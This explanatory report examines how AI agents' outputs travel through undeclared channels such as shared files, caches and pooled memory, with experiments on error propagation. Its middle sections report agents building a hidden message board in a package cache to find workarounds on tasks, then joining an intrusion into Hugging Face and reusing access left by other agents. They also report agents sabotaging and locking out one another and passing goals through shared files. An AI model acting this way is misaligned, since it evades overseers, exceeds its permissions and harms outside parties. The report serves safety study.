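# How the effects of AI agents' outputs build up through undeclared channels

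## What undeclared channels are

An undeclared channel is a route by which an AI agent's output reaches a user whom the agent's operator has not recorded or planned for. For example, an agent can save a file in a shared folder for one purpose, and another agent, program or person can later find it and rely on it for a different purpose. Any mistake in the file is passed on, and the people who run the first agent have no particular reason to hear about it. Software engineers have long had trouble with programs that depend on each other's output in undeclared ways. More recently, language models have begun to both write and read such files.

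### Agents and what they leave behind

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model running in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, describes a loop in which the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and starts again. Surrounding software, which the report calls the harness, turns the model's text into actions such as running a command or saving a document, and feeds the results back to the model. The loop lets an agent try another approach when one fails. An organization can also run many instances of the same agent at once, each with its own working context, so one instance's output can reach another that has no record of having written it.

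When a task ends, the agent's loop stops, but much of its output remains. An artifact is anything an agent produces that outlasts its task: a file, a record, a message, a piece of code, or an entry in a cache (a store of copies that saves programs from fetching the same thing twice). In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of several hundred papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) list tickets, spreadsheets, calendars and dashboards among the places where this output ends up. They point out that such objects can trigger automated processes, and that later readers, human or machine, may treat them as settled evidence. An artifact can also sit in storage with no influence until a later search brings it back into use.

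A consumer is any agent, program or person that uses an output as an input. Both a manager who skims a summary and a script that parses it are consumers.

In an invented example, the sales team at a garden furniture company runs an agent that reads the past week's orders every Monday, writes a one-page summary for the sales manager and saves it to a shared folder. One Monday, an order for 200 chairs appears in two of the order lists and the agent counts it twice, so the summary lists 1,200 chairs sold instead of 1,000. The manager reads the summary, notices nothing odd and closes it.

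The operations team has its own agent, which is instructed to forecast demand from the latest sales figures. It searches the shared folder, finds the summary, and predicts sales of 1,200 chairs for the coming week. That night a purchasing program, an ordinary script with no language model, reads the forecast and orders 1,200 chairs. The warehouse ends up with 200 more than it needs.

The sales team's agent is the originating agent, the one whose output we are following. The forecasting agent is a downstream agent, since it acts on something an earlier agent produced. The error made two hops, from the summary to the forecast and from the forecast to the order. Nobody attacked anything, and both the forecasting agent and the purchasing program did what their owners wanted.

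### Undeclared consumers in machine learning

The idea goes back to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google. Technical debt is an engineers' metaphor for the extra work that building something quickly creates later, and the paper lists ways in which systems that learn from data accumulate it. One is the undeclared consumer. A team builds a model, and its predictions go into files or logs that other people can open. Without access controls, another system may start using those predictions as an input without anyone telling the team. The motive is usually innocent, because engineers with a deadline use the most convenient signal.

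The harm comes from what Sculley and colleagues call hidden tight coupling. Two systems are coupled when a change in one alters how the other behaves, and here the people making the change don't know about the second system. Even an improvement can do damage, as in their example of a model that has adapted to a badly calibrated input signal and is disrupted when the signal is silently corrected. In the furniture company, suppose the double count went on for months, and the operations team noticed that its forecasts ran high and told the forecasting agent to cut every figure by a sixth. This brings 1,200 down to the correct 1,000. When the sales team later fixes its summary, the agent still makes the cut, so the forecast falls to about 833 and the company runs short of chairs.

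Undeclared consumers can also create feedback loops, in which a system's output comes back to influence that system. Sculley and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data. A shop's recommendation model, for example, learns from clicks, but customers can click only on the items it shows them. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the outside world. The paper's example is a pair of stock-market prediction models at two different investment companies. An improvement or a bug in one model changes what its owner bids and buys, which may change what the other company's model does. The two companies share no code or data feed, and neither needs to know about the other's model. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when they work slowly, as they do when the models are updated infrequently.

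The paper draws on its writers' experience with live systems. It does not count undeclared consumers or measure the problems they cause, so it establishes the mechanism but not how often it occurs. The problem is probably worse with AI agents. In 2015 an engineer had to write the code that read somebody else's log file, so at least one person had chosen the connection. An agent with access to a folder can find a promising file and read it within a single task, without any person choosing the connection.

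### Coordination through traces

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to explain how termites build. Biologists use it for activity that passes from one individual to another through marks in a shared environment. As Theraulaz and Bonabeau recount in *A Brief History of Stigmergy* (1999), the term resolved the apparent paradox that each insect works as if it were alone, yet the colony's work looks coordinated. Termites coordinate through the pile of soil they are building, because each one drops its grain where similar grains have already piled up.

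The systems theorist Francis Heylighen has since generalized stigmergy well beyond insects. *Ledger-State Stigmergy* (2026) summarizes his account as four components: an agent that acts, a medium in which traces persist, the trace itself, and a rule that links a trace to the next action. The medium can be a termite mound, a software repository or a wiki. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to language-model agents that work through shared documents, code repositories, annotations and task queues. Stigmergy can also occur without anyone arranging it. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues gave several agents a common store but described it in the agents' instructions as private workspace, and some of the agents used it to complete each other's calculations.

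Stigmergy is useful for thinking about undeclared channels because whoever finds a trace can use it without knowing who made it or for what purpose. Heylighen counts this as a strength in his essay *Stigmergy*. The forecasting agent is in the same position when it reads the sales summary.

Heylighen describes stigmergic systems as self-correcting. His example is Wikipedia, where a reader who spots a mistake is prompted to fix it. This seems right for Wikipedia, but it depends on readers who know something about the topic from elsewhere. The forecasting agent had no second source for chair sales. In Heylighen's other example, the ant trail, ants follow stronger trails more readily and strengthen them further by following them. In this process, a trace gains influence as it is used, but use is poor evidence of accuracy when the users cannot check what they read.

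### Declared, undeclared, and unknown to whom

A channel is declared if the deployer, the organization that runs the agent and answers for it, has recorded the route and its consumer or planned for them. Otherwise it is undeclared, even if an employee knows about it. Someone in the furniture company's operations team could probably describe the path from summary to purchase order from memory, but unless that knowledge is written down, the person about to change the summary will not find it.

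An error passes through a declared channel as easily as through an undeclared one, but the record of a declared channel makes it possible to warn the consumer or ask it what went wrong.

The distinction between declared and undeclared channels is separate from the one between explicit and implicit flow. *AgentFlow* (2026), a tool that analyzes the code of agent programs, treats messages and handoffs between agents as explicit flow. Flow is implicit when one agent writes to a shared memory or state object and another reads from it. Implicit flow is more likely to go unrecorded, but a deployer can document a shared folder and everyone who reads from it. An explicit message can also gain an undeclared consumer when its recipient forwards it.

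People often say that "nobody knew" who was using an output. That can mean several things, and they call for different responses.

- The consumer may be unknown only to the agent. The sales team knows that the forecasting agent reads the summary and has written this down, but the summary agent's instructions mention only the sales manager. The channel is declared. The trouble is that the agent writes for a person who might question a strange total, and leaves out the warnings or exact definitions that a program would need. Adding a line to its instructions may be enough.
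- The consumer may be unknown to the deployer, although someone else knows about it. If a supplier's analysts download the summary through an old guest account, they know very well where their numbers come from. The furniture company does not, and cannot tell them about a correction. This is the situation that Sculley and colleagues had in mind.
- The consumer may be unknown to everyone. The forecasting agent's instructions named no file. It used the summary this Monday and may use something else next Monday, and no person made either choice. Only an access log would reveal the connection, if the company keeps one and somebody reads it.

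Agents make the last case more common. It is also the hardest to deal with by asking around, because there is nobody to ask.

### Spreading and compounding

In this story, the error spread without growing. The summary listed 200 chairs too many, and 200 surplus chairs ended up in a warehouse. If twenty programs had read the summary, the damage would have been wider, but each would have had an error of the same size.

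An effect compounds when it grows as it passes from one agent to the next. Suppose the forecasting agent projects a trend from sales of 1,000 chairs last week and a reported 1,200 this week. That is growth of 20 percent, so it predicts 1,440 for next week. This week's true figure was 1,000, from which it would have predicted 1,000. The excess has grown from 200 to 440 in one step, even though the forecasting agent made no arithmetical mistake.

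A feedback loop gives an effect further chances to grow. Suppose a pricing program discounts the chairs because the warehouse is full. Sales rise, the next summary correctly reports the increase, and the forecast goes up again. Every new figure in the folder is now accurate, and correcting the original summary would not bring the orders back down. Other loops reduce errors. For example, a purchasing program that subtracts unsold stock from the next order would clear 200 spare chairs within a week. Whether an effect grows or shrinks depends on how much of it remains after each hop.

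Effects can compound without a loop, as a small experiment by Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* illustrates. They took 100 BuzzFeed news articles and had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each. An older model, GPT-3.5, then rewrote every article repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or in a humorous tone, and after each rewrite tried to answer the questions from the new text. Correct answers fell from about 96 percent to under 60 percent by the eighth rewrite. The loss was roughly five points each time, so a reviewer comparing consecutive versions would have seen only a modest decline. GPT-3.5 is weak by current standards, and a request for humor invites distortion, so this rate should not be assumed to hold for present-day agents.

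Hammond and colleagues include the experiment in a wider classification of what can go wrong when many AI agents interact. Undeclared channels belong mostly under what they call network effects, which include the propagation of errors, while feedback loops come under a separate heading, destabilizing dynamics. They observe that a system can work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm globally, and that some risks of this kind arise from agents' incompetence or vulnerability, whatever their objectives. They suggest, among other things, monitoring whole networks as well as the systems within them. This is sound advice for a network whose connections are known, but undeclared channels are connections that nobody has recorded.

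### How common the situation is

Nobody has counted how many undeclared channels exist. The best picture of current practice comes from Reid and colleagues, who consulted people at online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and agent startups. They reported that in mid-2026 organizations typically had several agents but rarely connected them on purpose. The main exception was coding tools that start worker agents to handle parts of a job in parallel. Customer-facing agents mostly had narrow duties, such as extracting information from submitted forms, and when one agent handed a case to another, it usually passed on the whole original context.

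Effects between agents may already be a problem, even though firms design few connections between them. Reid and colleagues add that productivity agents working for different people in the same organization may interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Software suppliers are also building agents into everyday office tools, which gives them to staff who never set out to deploy one. Agents could therefore connect by accident in the places where most office work already happens.

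In this finding, "may meet" describes a possibility. The consultations did not measure how often it occurs, and could hardly have done so, because a company can report only the connections it has noticed.

Some of the missing connections also lead outside the company. Reid and colleagues warn that a firm may believe it controls every agent in a system when a customer or supplier has connected an agent of its own. That agent then uses a service the firm built for human customers, but does not appear on the firm's list of its own agents.

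## Shared caches, files and memory as accidental channels

Agents use most shared storage for mundane reasons, such as to avoid repeating a calculation. The storage becomes an undeclared channel as soon as one agent acts on something another happened to leave there. In the second half of 2026, researchers produced this effect in a small controlled experiment, and OpenAI found a very large case of it in its own test systems.

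### Four agents and a scratch store

Abrahamsson and colleagues at Tampere University in Finland ran the controlled experiment in a deliberately minimal setting. Each run has four agents, all copies of one model. Two get self-contained arithmetic problems. The other two each get half of a single calculation. Each can work out one of the two numbers needed for the final answer but lacks the information to work out the other. No instruction mentions other agents.

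All four agents also share a key-value store, which is a collection of named entries. Entries don't include their author's name. The instructions, however, describe the store as attached to the agent's workspace, so that the agent doesn't have to repeat intermediate work. At each step an agent can list the entry names, read an entry, write an entry, or submit its answer and finish. It has at most 20 steps.

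In one run on 31 October 2026, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, agent 0 had to add up the digits of 861298 and agent 2 those of 659838. Their tasks called the two sums C_B and C_A, and the final answer was one times the other. Agents 1 and 3 each had to find the eighth term of a number sequence. The run went as follows:

1. All four agents listed the store and found it empty.
2. Each wrote down its own result. Agent 0 saved C_B as 34 and agent 2 saved C_A as 39. Agents 1 and 3 both chose the name "eighth_term", so agent 3's value of 77 replaced agent 1's value of 52.
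3. Agents 0 and 2 listed the store again and saw each other's entries.
4. Agent 0 read 39 and agent 2 read 34.
5. Both listed the store once more and submitted 1326, the correct answer.

This took just under three minutes. In that time agent 1 read "eighth_term", got 77, noted that the cached figure was wrong and submitted its own answer, 52. It could catch the error because its task contained everything needed to work out the answer. Agents 0 and 2 didn't have enough information to make the same check. If agent 2 had miscounted and saved 38, agent 0 would have submitted 1292 with no way of noticing, like the forecasting agent with its chairs.

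### Writing, and then looking again

Abrahamsson and colleagues tested nine models, with 50 or 100 runs for each. A second researcher in the group then rebuilt the whole environment from a written protocol, without access to the original system, so that most of the results exist in two versions. These are the counts from the original version, leaving out runs that failed for technical reasons:

| Model | Valid runs | An agent holding half the calculation wrote to the store | Some agent read another's entry | Both halves' agents submitted the right answer |
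|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 34 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| GPT-5 nano | 49 | 49 | 45 | 15 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 49 | 34 | 26 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96 | 30 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50 | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models differ mainly in whether they write. Across both versions there were 501 valid runs in which a listing showed an agent somebody else's entry, and in 493 of them a cross-agent read followed. Gemini 3.7 Flash looks like a model that keeps to itself, but its agents simply never had anything to find. When the researchers put the partner's number into the store beforehand, both agents got the right answer in 50 runs out of 50. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on a model's apparent reserve, since one talkative neighbor may be enough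 to end it. (The experiment did not test that directly, because every run used copies of a single model.)

A follow-up in early November tested what the success depended on. In one condition, each agent got a private store with the same instructions and operations as the shared one. For GPT-6 Astra, joint success fell from 49 of 50 runs to 0 in the original version and from 47 of 50 to 0 in the rebuilt one. The agents still wrote notes. In the original version, they also used the store more, with about six operations per agent instead of five, because they kept checking for a number that never arrived. Since the interface was the same, only the sharing can explain the difference.

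In another condition, the researchers removed the clause "check your workspace again before submitting" from the instructions. Cross-agent reading by GPT-6 Astra dropped from 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50 in both versions, mostly because of timing. Every agent listed the store at the start, when it was empty, and the partner's entry typically appeared one step later. With the clause, 99 of 100 agents in the original version looked again after their partner had written, but none did without it. The model also wrote less often without the clause, in 28 of 50 runs instead of all 50.

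GPT-5.4 mini showed a smaller drop in the original version, from 33 runs to 11, and no drop in the rebuilt one. The result for the rebuilt version is hard to interpret because badly formatted replies eliminated many runs, disproportionately those in which the agent was about to write.

The clause opened a channel that had been almost closed, yet it looks harmless. Someone running agents might add it to make them more careful, and a colleague reviewing the change would see nothing about other agents or shared data.

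### Collisions and intentions

Some of the counted cross-agent reads had nothing to do with cooperation. In the rebuilt version, with differently worded tasks, GPT-5 nano read other agents' entries in 17 of 50 runs, although none of its agents listed the store. They read entries by name, and had picked names like "calc" and "temp". In 61 of the 76 reads, the agent had earlier written an entry under the same name, another agent had since overwritten it, and the first agent got back the new value. Joint success in these runs was zero. Excluding names the reader had used itself reduces the number of runs with cross-agent reads from 17 to 2.

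Collisions like these are poor evidence of coordination, but they are still a route for errors, and arguably a worse one. An agent that finds an unfamiliar entry may wonder where it came from, but an agent that reads back "temp" has every reason to assume the value is its own. Copies of the same model may be especially prone to such collisions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early version of a game-building exercise in which 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

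Even when agents read a store deliberately, the writers may not have meant to communicate. The private-store runs suggest that they did not. GPT-6 Astra's agents wrote in 50 of 50 runs whether or not anyone else could see the result, which fits the behavior of an agent keeping notes for itself. But the instructions were identical, so the agents could not have known whether their store was private or shared, and the comparison doesn't show what they would do if they knew.

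The readers mostly seem to have been looking up a variable. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning of 381 agents that held half a calculation and had read another agent's entry. Only 21 mentioned another party. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent, for example, expected a value to be "in the cache from another worker". Twenty of the 21 did so before seeing anyone else's entry, so they probably inferred the other party from the wording of the task.

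The experiment's main limitation is that the task wording named the missing number, so an agent that needed C_A could easily recognize an entry called C_A as relevant. Real files seldom match an agent's needs so closely. In the rebuilt version with its own task wording, GPT-6 Astra's agents still read other agents' entries in 41 of 50 runs but reached joint success in only 13. The researchers caution that other settings changed too, so the wording may not account for the whole difference. The tasks were also very short, and nearly all the runs included an invitation to look at the workspace again. The experiment establishes that an undisclosed shared store can carry information that changes what agents do, but its percentages should not be taken as rates for ordinary deployments.

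### Answering a stranger's note

In *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)*, Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent finds a message plainly addressed to others. They used groups of five agents. Each agent had to predict the outputs of eight hidden mathematical functions after sampling each at a limited number of points, and its score depended only on its own predictions.

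In the first part of the study, the agents had a message board, which the instructions announced but did not ask them to use. Across 13 models, use ranged from no messages (GPT-6 Luna) to about 35 a run (GPT-6 Astra). Google's Gemini 4 Argon raised its average score from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect, by planning the sampling jointly. But posting did not always help. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mostly posted summaries after finishing, and in the runs with the larger sampling allowances and fully shared tasks, no other agent read them.

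The second part is closer to an accidental channel. The researchers removed the board and placed a shared folder among the agents' working files without announcing it. It held one text file, a request to pool data signed by a fictitious "Agent 006". GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra wrote messages in the folder in every run where agents could sample each function only four or eight times. They wrote less when they had 32 samples and more when the agents shared tasks.

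Other models reacted differently to the same note. Of GPT-6 Luna's 150 agents, 149 came across it and none wrote a reply. Some of Fable's agents dismissed it in their reasoning as irrelevant to their assignment or possibly untrustworthy.

When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. The instructions in every condition told agents to explore the whole workspace and read its files, so they were almost certain to find the note if there was one. Eichhorn and colleagues therefore have good evidence about what happens after a first message, but little about where first messages come from.

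### The package cache at OpenAI

OpenAI runs its models through training exercises and tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. To let agents install software there, the company gave them access to an internal copy of Artifactory, a commercial service that stores software packages. Most of the agents were supposed to work without contact with each other, but many used the same Artifactory service and login. According to an investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, the service was not designed to hide one user's activity from another. The first message came from an agent that was missing a file.

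OpenAI's technical report dates the first message to 12 May 2026. An agent in a training run needed a protein database file it could not reach, reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have it, and left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began to discover such notes. Agents could read and write them with the ordinary shared login, without exploiting a security flaw.

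Over the next two months, several people at OpenAI saw parts of what was going on:

- In late May an internal team observed an agent using the message board.
- On 27 June a security alert led responders to a test whose agents were using the package store as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 4 July heavy agent traffic knocked the service out. OpenAI took it offline the next day and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the board. The leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered.

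Tests resumed on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July the agents had a new board, where they wrote their messages as folder names.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. The agents were working on a set of cybersecurity exercises, some of which were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck on the impossible ones searched the package store for a workaround and noticed paths in the cache that other agents had fetched. One of them asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

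OpenAI found the connection through an account alert and matching credentials, not by watching the board. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. On 19 July, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to the package store. The next day, investigators matched credentials from their own inquiry with ones that Hugging Face had already replaced. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July. It acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests. The company estimates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion.

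So the channel was in use, with one interruption, for about ten weeks. Somebody at OpenAI knew something about it for much of that time, but it stayed undeclared because the knowledge did not reach the people deciding whether to restart the tests and with what precautions.

Unlike in the Tampere experiment, many of the agents in this case clearly wrote in order to be read. METR found that they began their messages with "zz", apparently because their usual tool for reading the cache sorted entries in reverse alphabetical order, which put these messages at the top. About 1.2 million of the roughly 20 million entries in that part of the cache began this way. OpenAI had not intended the cache to be a channel, but by July the agents were deliberately using it as one.

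OpenAI's account suggests how agents' notes to themselves can turn into communication between agents. In its training records, OpenAI found agents that had written notes into shared systems, often as a memory aid or to test something. Other agents found the notes and inferred that they were not alone. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training in which agents learned to collaborate through an official tool, and that later training rewarded the improvised version. This is the company's own interpretation, but it is consistent with the two experiments, one showing that agents leave notes for themselves and the other that some models readily answer notes they find.

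Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched never joined in. Those on the board came overwhelmingly from the hardest tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved correctly by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed there. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation argues that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Shared storage was necessary for what happened, but agents also needed a reason to search it.

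METR's totals are approximate. Its three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and over a thousand very long transcripts to review, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they warn made mistakes. OpenAI also chose the period they examined. However, they traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the agents in the transcripts produced well over 95 percent of the board's relevant activity.

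The material on the board also outlasted the agents that put it there. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model in a separate test found files that earlier agents had left in the cache and used them to regain access the earlier agents had obtained. Models from more than one company have shown this pattern. Anderson cites a report by the UK AI Security Institute that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs and used accounts that other agents had created.

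### Memory pooled across users

In all these cases an agent had to look for the material. Many agents also have a long-term memory, where the surrounding software does much of the searching. It finds relevant past entries and adds them to what the model reads. If the memory holds entries from several users, one person's material can appear in another person's session even though nobody looked for it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes work by Mudgal and colleagues that traced leaks between users to searches of memory pooled across users.

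The information that travels this way may be correct. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that helps a research group. The agent learns one scientist's preferred methods for crystallography experiments and saves them in a shared "playbook" to make future work faster. Later, a different user asks what the group has been doing, and the agent's summary of the playbook reveals the first scientist's unpublished research direction. No attacker is involved in this leak, which happens because the agent saved what was useful and had no way to mark what was private.

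Errors in stored material are harder to contain when agents share the store. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, points out that corrupt entries can spread through a shared store faster than safety checks on individual agents can catch them, because each agent trusts the store. An agent acting on a corrupt entry looks normal when checked on its own, because it is consulting its usual memory and responding sensibly to what it found there.

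Turning off the memory feature may not stop agents from influencing later ones either. The survey of memory security also describes an experiment in which researchers used system prompts to give agents undesirable goals. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, including one running a different model. When the researchers disabled the dedicated memory, some agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

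### Actions as another agent's input

An agent can influence other agents without leaving them a note, by changing a machine they share. If it restarts a server or replaces a program, the next agent to use the machine has to interpret the change. Anthropic studied an extreme case in August 2026. It asked three copies of the same model to convert one Python program on a shared machine, each into a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

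Each agent was following a legitimate instruction, but the three instructions could not all succeed. Each agent could see that its work kept being undone. With every model, the agents quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose, and they began to interfere with the others while protecting their own changes. The other agents saw this interference and took it as confirmation. An overwritten program shows that somebody acted but not why, so an agent cannot tell from it whether the other was a saboteur or a colleague with conflicting orders.

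Some runs ended when one agent shut the others out, and others when all but one gave up. In the rest, the agents agreed on a truce, typically after leaving explanations in text files or in the comments that accompany code changes, and asked for a human to decide. With Mythos 5, 98 percent of runs ended in a truce, although in some an agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or were still unresolved when time ran out.

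Newer models seem to handle this better, but that does not show that capability alone solves the problem. Anthropic notes that its more capable models were also quicker to take forceful action. The company based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use, but it designed the experiment to make conflict unavoidable and gave no figure for how often the behavior occurs in practice.

Some of Anthropic's other experiments show milder versions of the same thing. In one, agents sharing a system with limited capacity had no way to coordinate, so each kept submitting jobs rapidly. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An agent did not have to read anything the others had written to be affected by them.

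In a pricing game, three to eight agents sold the same goods, each instructed to maximize its own profit. Even after the researchers removed every means of direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public price listings.

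## How an output changes the agents that read it

Every agent that reads a file has a chance to stop an error in it by comparing the file with something else it knows and discarding the part that doesn't fit. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, agents did this less often than one might hope, and much depended on what they had besides the file.

### What arrives and what stays behind

When the forecasting agent at the furniture company opened the sales summary, it had only its own instructions and that one page. It didn't have the order lists, and it couldn't tell that the sales agent had written the page for a manager. Most downstream agents are in this position. For example, *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which each agent works in its own conversation and can share its reasoning with another agent only by putting it in a message or a file.

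The agent that reads the summary then produces its own output, a forecast of 1,200 chairs. The summary isn't attached, so whoever uses the forecast is one step further from the order lists.

Whether a reader can notice a fault depends partly on the kind of fault. The sales summary could have gone wrong in several ways:

- It could contain a false fact, such as 1,200 chairs sold. A reader with a second source could check this.
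- It could have a slant in tone. If it describes an ordinary week as a breakthrough, every figure may be correct and the forecast may still come out too high.
- It could lack a constraint. Suppose orders above 1,000 chairs need the finance department's approval, and the summary leaves this out or mentions it as a formality. The reader then has no wrong statement to find.
- It could contain a mistaken instruction, such as "order 1,200 chairs today". The reader has to decide whether to follow it, and developers train agents to follow instructions.

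### A wrong answer in the message

*When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a false statement makes an agent give up a correct answer. One agent drafted an answer to a question and a second agent gave the final one. The questions required writing database queries, combining facts from several passages, or understanding a passage. The second agent also received the material it needed to work out the answer. The researchers ran each question with and without the draft, which let them identify the questions the second agent could answer correctly by itself.

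Across five receiving models and five sets of questions, there were 2,667 such cases. Showing the draft changed the agent's answer from right to wrong in 297 of them, or 11 percent. In the worst combination of model and question set, the rate was 32 percent. The researchers examined 82 of the changed answers closely, and 77 matched the draft's wrong answer.

The agents apparently could not ignore the draft, although in principle extra information cannot hurt a reader who is free to ignore it. In the step-by-step reasoning of two of the stronger models, Gong and colleagues found that the agents typically cited the correct evidence but followed the draft anyway. Letting an agent answer before it saw the draft did not protect it, and neither did explicitly telling it to put the evidence first. The researchers could not determine whether the draft displaces the agent's own reasoning or the agent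 gives the draft too much weight.

Accepting a draft is often sensible, though. When the first agent was right, withholding its draft lowered the second agent's accuracy by 21 to 25 percentage points. Even a wrong draft sometimes contained intermediate steps that helped the second agent with questions it would otherwise have failed. For agents with their own evidence, the gains and losses almost cancelled out on average, so ignoring every draft would have achieved very little.

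### A slant that survives rewriting

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, studied judgments that have no agreed right answer. Their cases came from the 2025 campaign in Taiwan to recall elected officials (remove them by a vote before their terms end). For each of 32 officials, agents read Wikipedia material and posts from the officials' Facebook pages, then gave a stance on the recall, a confidence level and a short reason. The researchers converted the seven stance levels, from strongly opposed to strongly in favor, to a scale from −1 to 1, so adjacent levels are a third of a point apart.

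Three agents judged each case in turn. Some chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in every possible order, and others used three copies of one of these models. The researchers chose these models because their training data ended before the votes. All the agents had the official material, and the second and third also saw the previous agent's stance, confidence and reason. In the main condition, only the first agent saw ten real comments from the social network Threads, mostly in favor of the recall. The researchers measured the difference between each agent's stance and the stance at the same position in a matching chain without the comments.

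The comments shifted the first agent by 0.171, about half a step, which moved the average verdict from mildly against the recall to almost neutral. The second agent shifted by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, although neither agent had seen the comments, so just under half of the original shift remained after two handoffs.

The influence shrank because each agent could go back to the official material. In 366 of the 576 handoffs, an agent received a stance that differed from the one it gave on the evidence alone. Agents changed the stance they received in 42 percent of these cases, including 22 percent in which they returned exactly to their own view. In the other 58 percent they kept it, and the next agent started from there. On average, agents moved about a quarter of the way back toward their own view. Hsu and colleagues call this partial re-anchoring. They inferred it from the stances agents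 ended up with, so it describes the pattern and may not match what happens inside the models.

A further set of runs showed that most of the slant passed between agents through the written reason. The researchers measured drift against the stance each agent took on the evidence alone, so the figures below are not comparable with the 0.171. Later agents drifted by 0.097 when agents passed on everything, by 0.067 when they passed on only the reason, and by 0.021 when they passed on only the stance and confidence.

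Only 4.9 percent of the first agents' reasons repeated arguments from the comments, so a reviewer who searched the reasons for borrowed claims would have found almost none. The agents that wrote the other 95 percent still shifted by 0.147, and their reasons were more negative in tone than those from matching runs without the comments. Ten comments with a more extreme tone produced roughly twice the shift of ten mild ones, while showing fifty comments instead of ten did not increase it.

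The evidence is weaker for comments against the recall. Ten of them moved the first agent by only 0.066, which could be chance, although the later agents' combined shift was statistically significant. The study covers only one political topic in one language.

### A requirement that becomes a remark

A handoff can mention a constraint and still lead the next agent to treat it as optional. In one scenario from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a company wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. A reviewing agent correctly notes that security approval is missing. A second agent writes the handoff and describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards. A third agent reads the handoff and acknowledges that approval is missing, but still asks to send the summary.

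Sun and colleagues compared several ways of writing the handoff over 1,296 runs in which the reviewer had spotted the problem. When the requirement passed through unchanged, no agent chose a forbidden action. When the handoff left the next agent to sort out the approval, the requirement lost its force in 77 percent of handoffs and the last agent chose a forbidden action in 61 percent. Repeated summarizing weakened the requirement more often, in 97 percent of handoffs, but led to a forbidden action in only 32 percent.

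The researchers then tested two fixes on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged. Without either fix, the last agent chose a forbidden action in 85 percent of runs. Restoring the full requirement (the instruction to stop, what is missing, who can approve it, and what to do meanwhile) reduced this to zero. Telling the last agent to check for authorization reduced it to 2 percent but left the handoff unchanged. If that handoff is a file in a shared folder, the next reader may not have been told to check.

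These percentages are probably higher than they would be in ordinary work, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the requirement. They also told the last agent to treat the handoff as authoritative and mere caveats as non-binding.

### Building on a bad start

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) followed answers through three roles. A planner proposed an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor solved the question with the planner's output in view, and a critic reviewed the result. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro filled the roles in eight arrangements. Barrak concluded that the planner's error rate was the strongest predictor of failure. That rate ranged from under 1 percent for Gemini on programming questions to 40 percent for GPT-4o on standardized exam questions.

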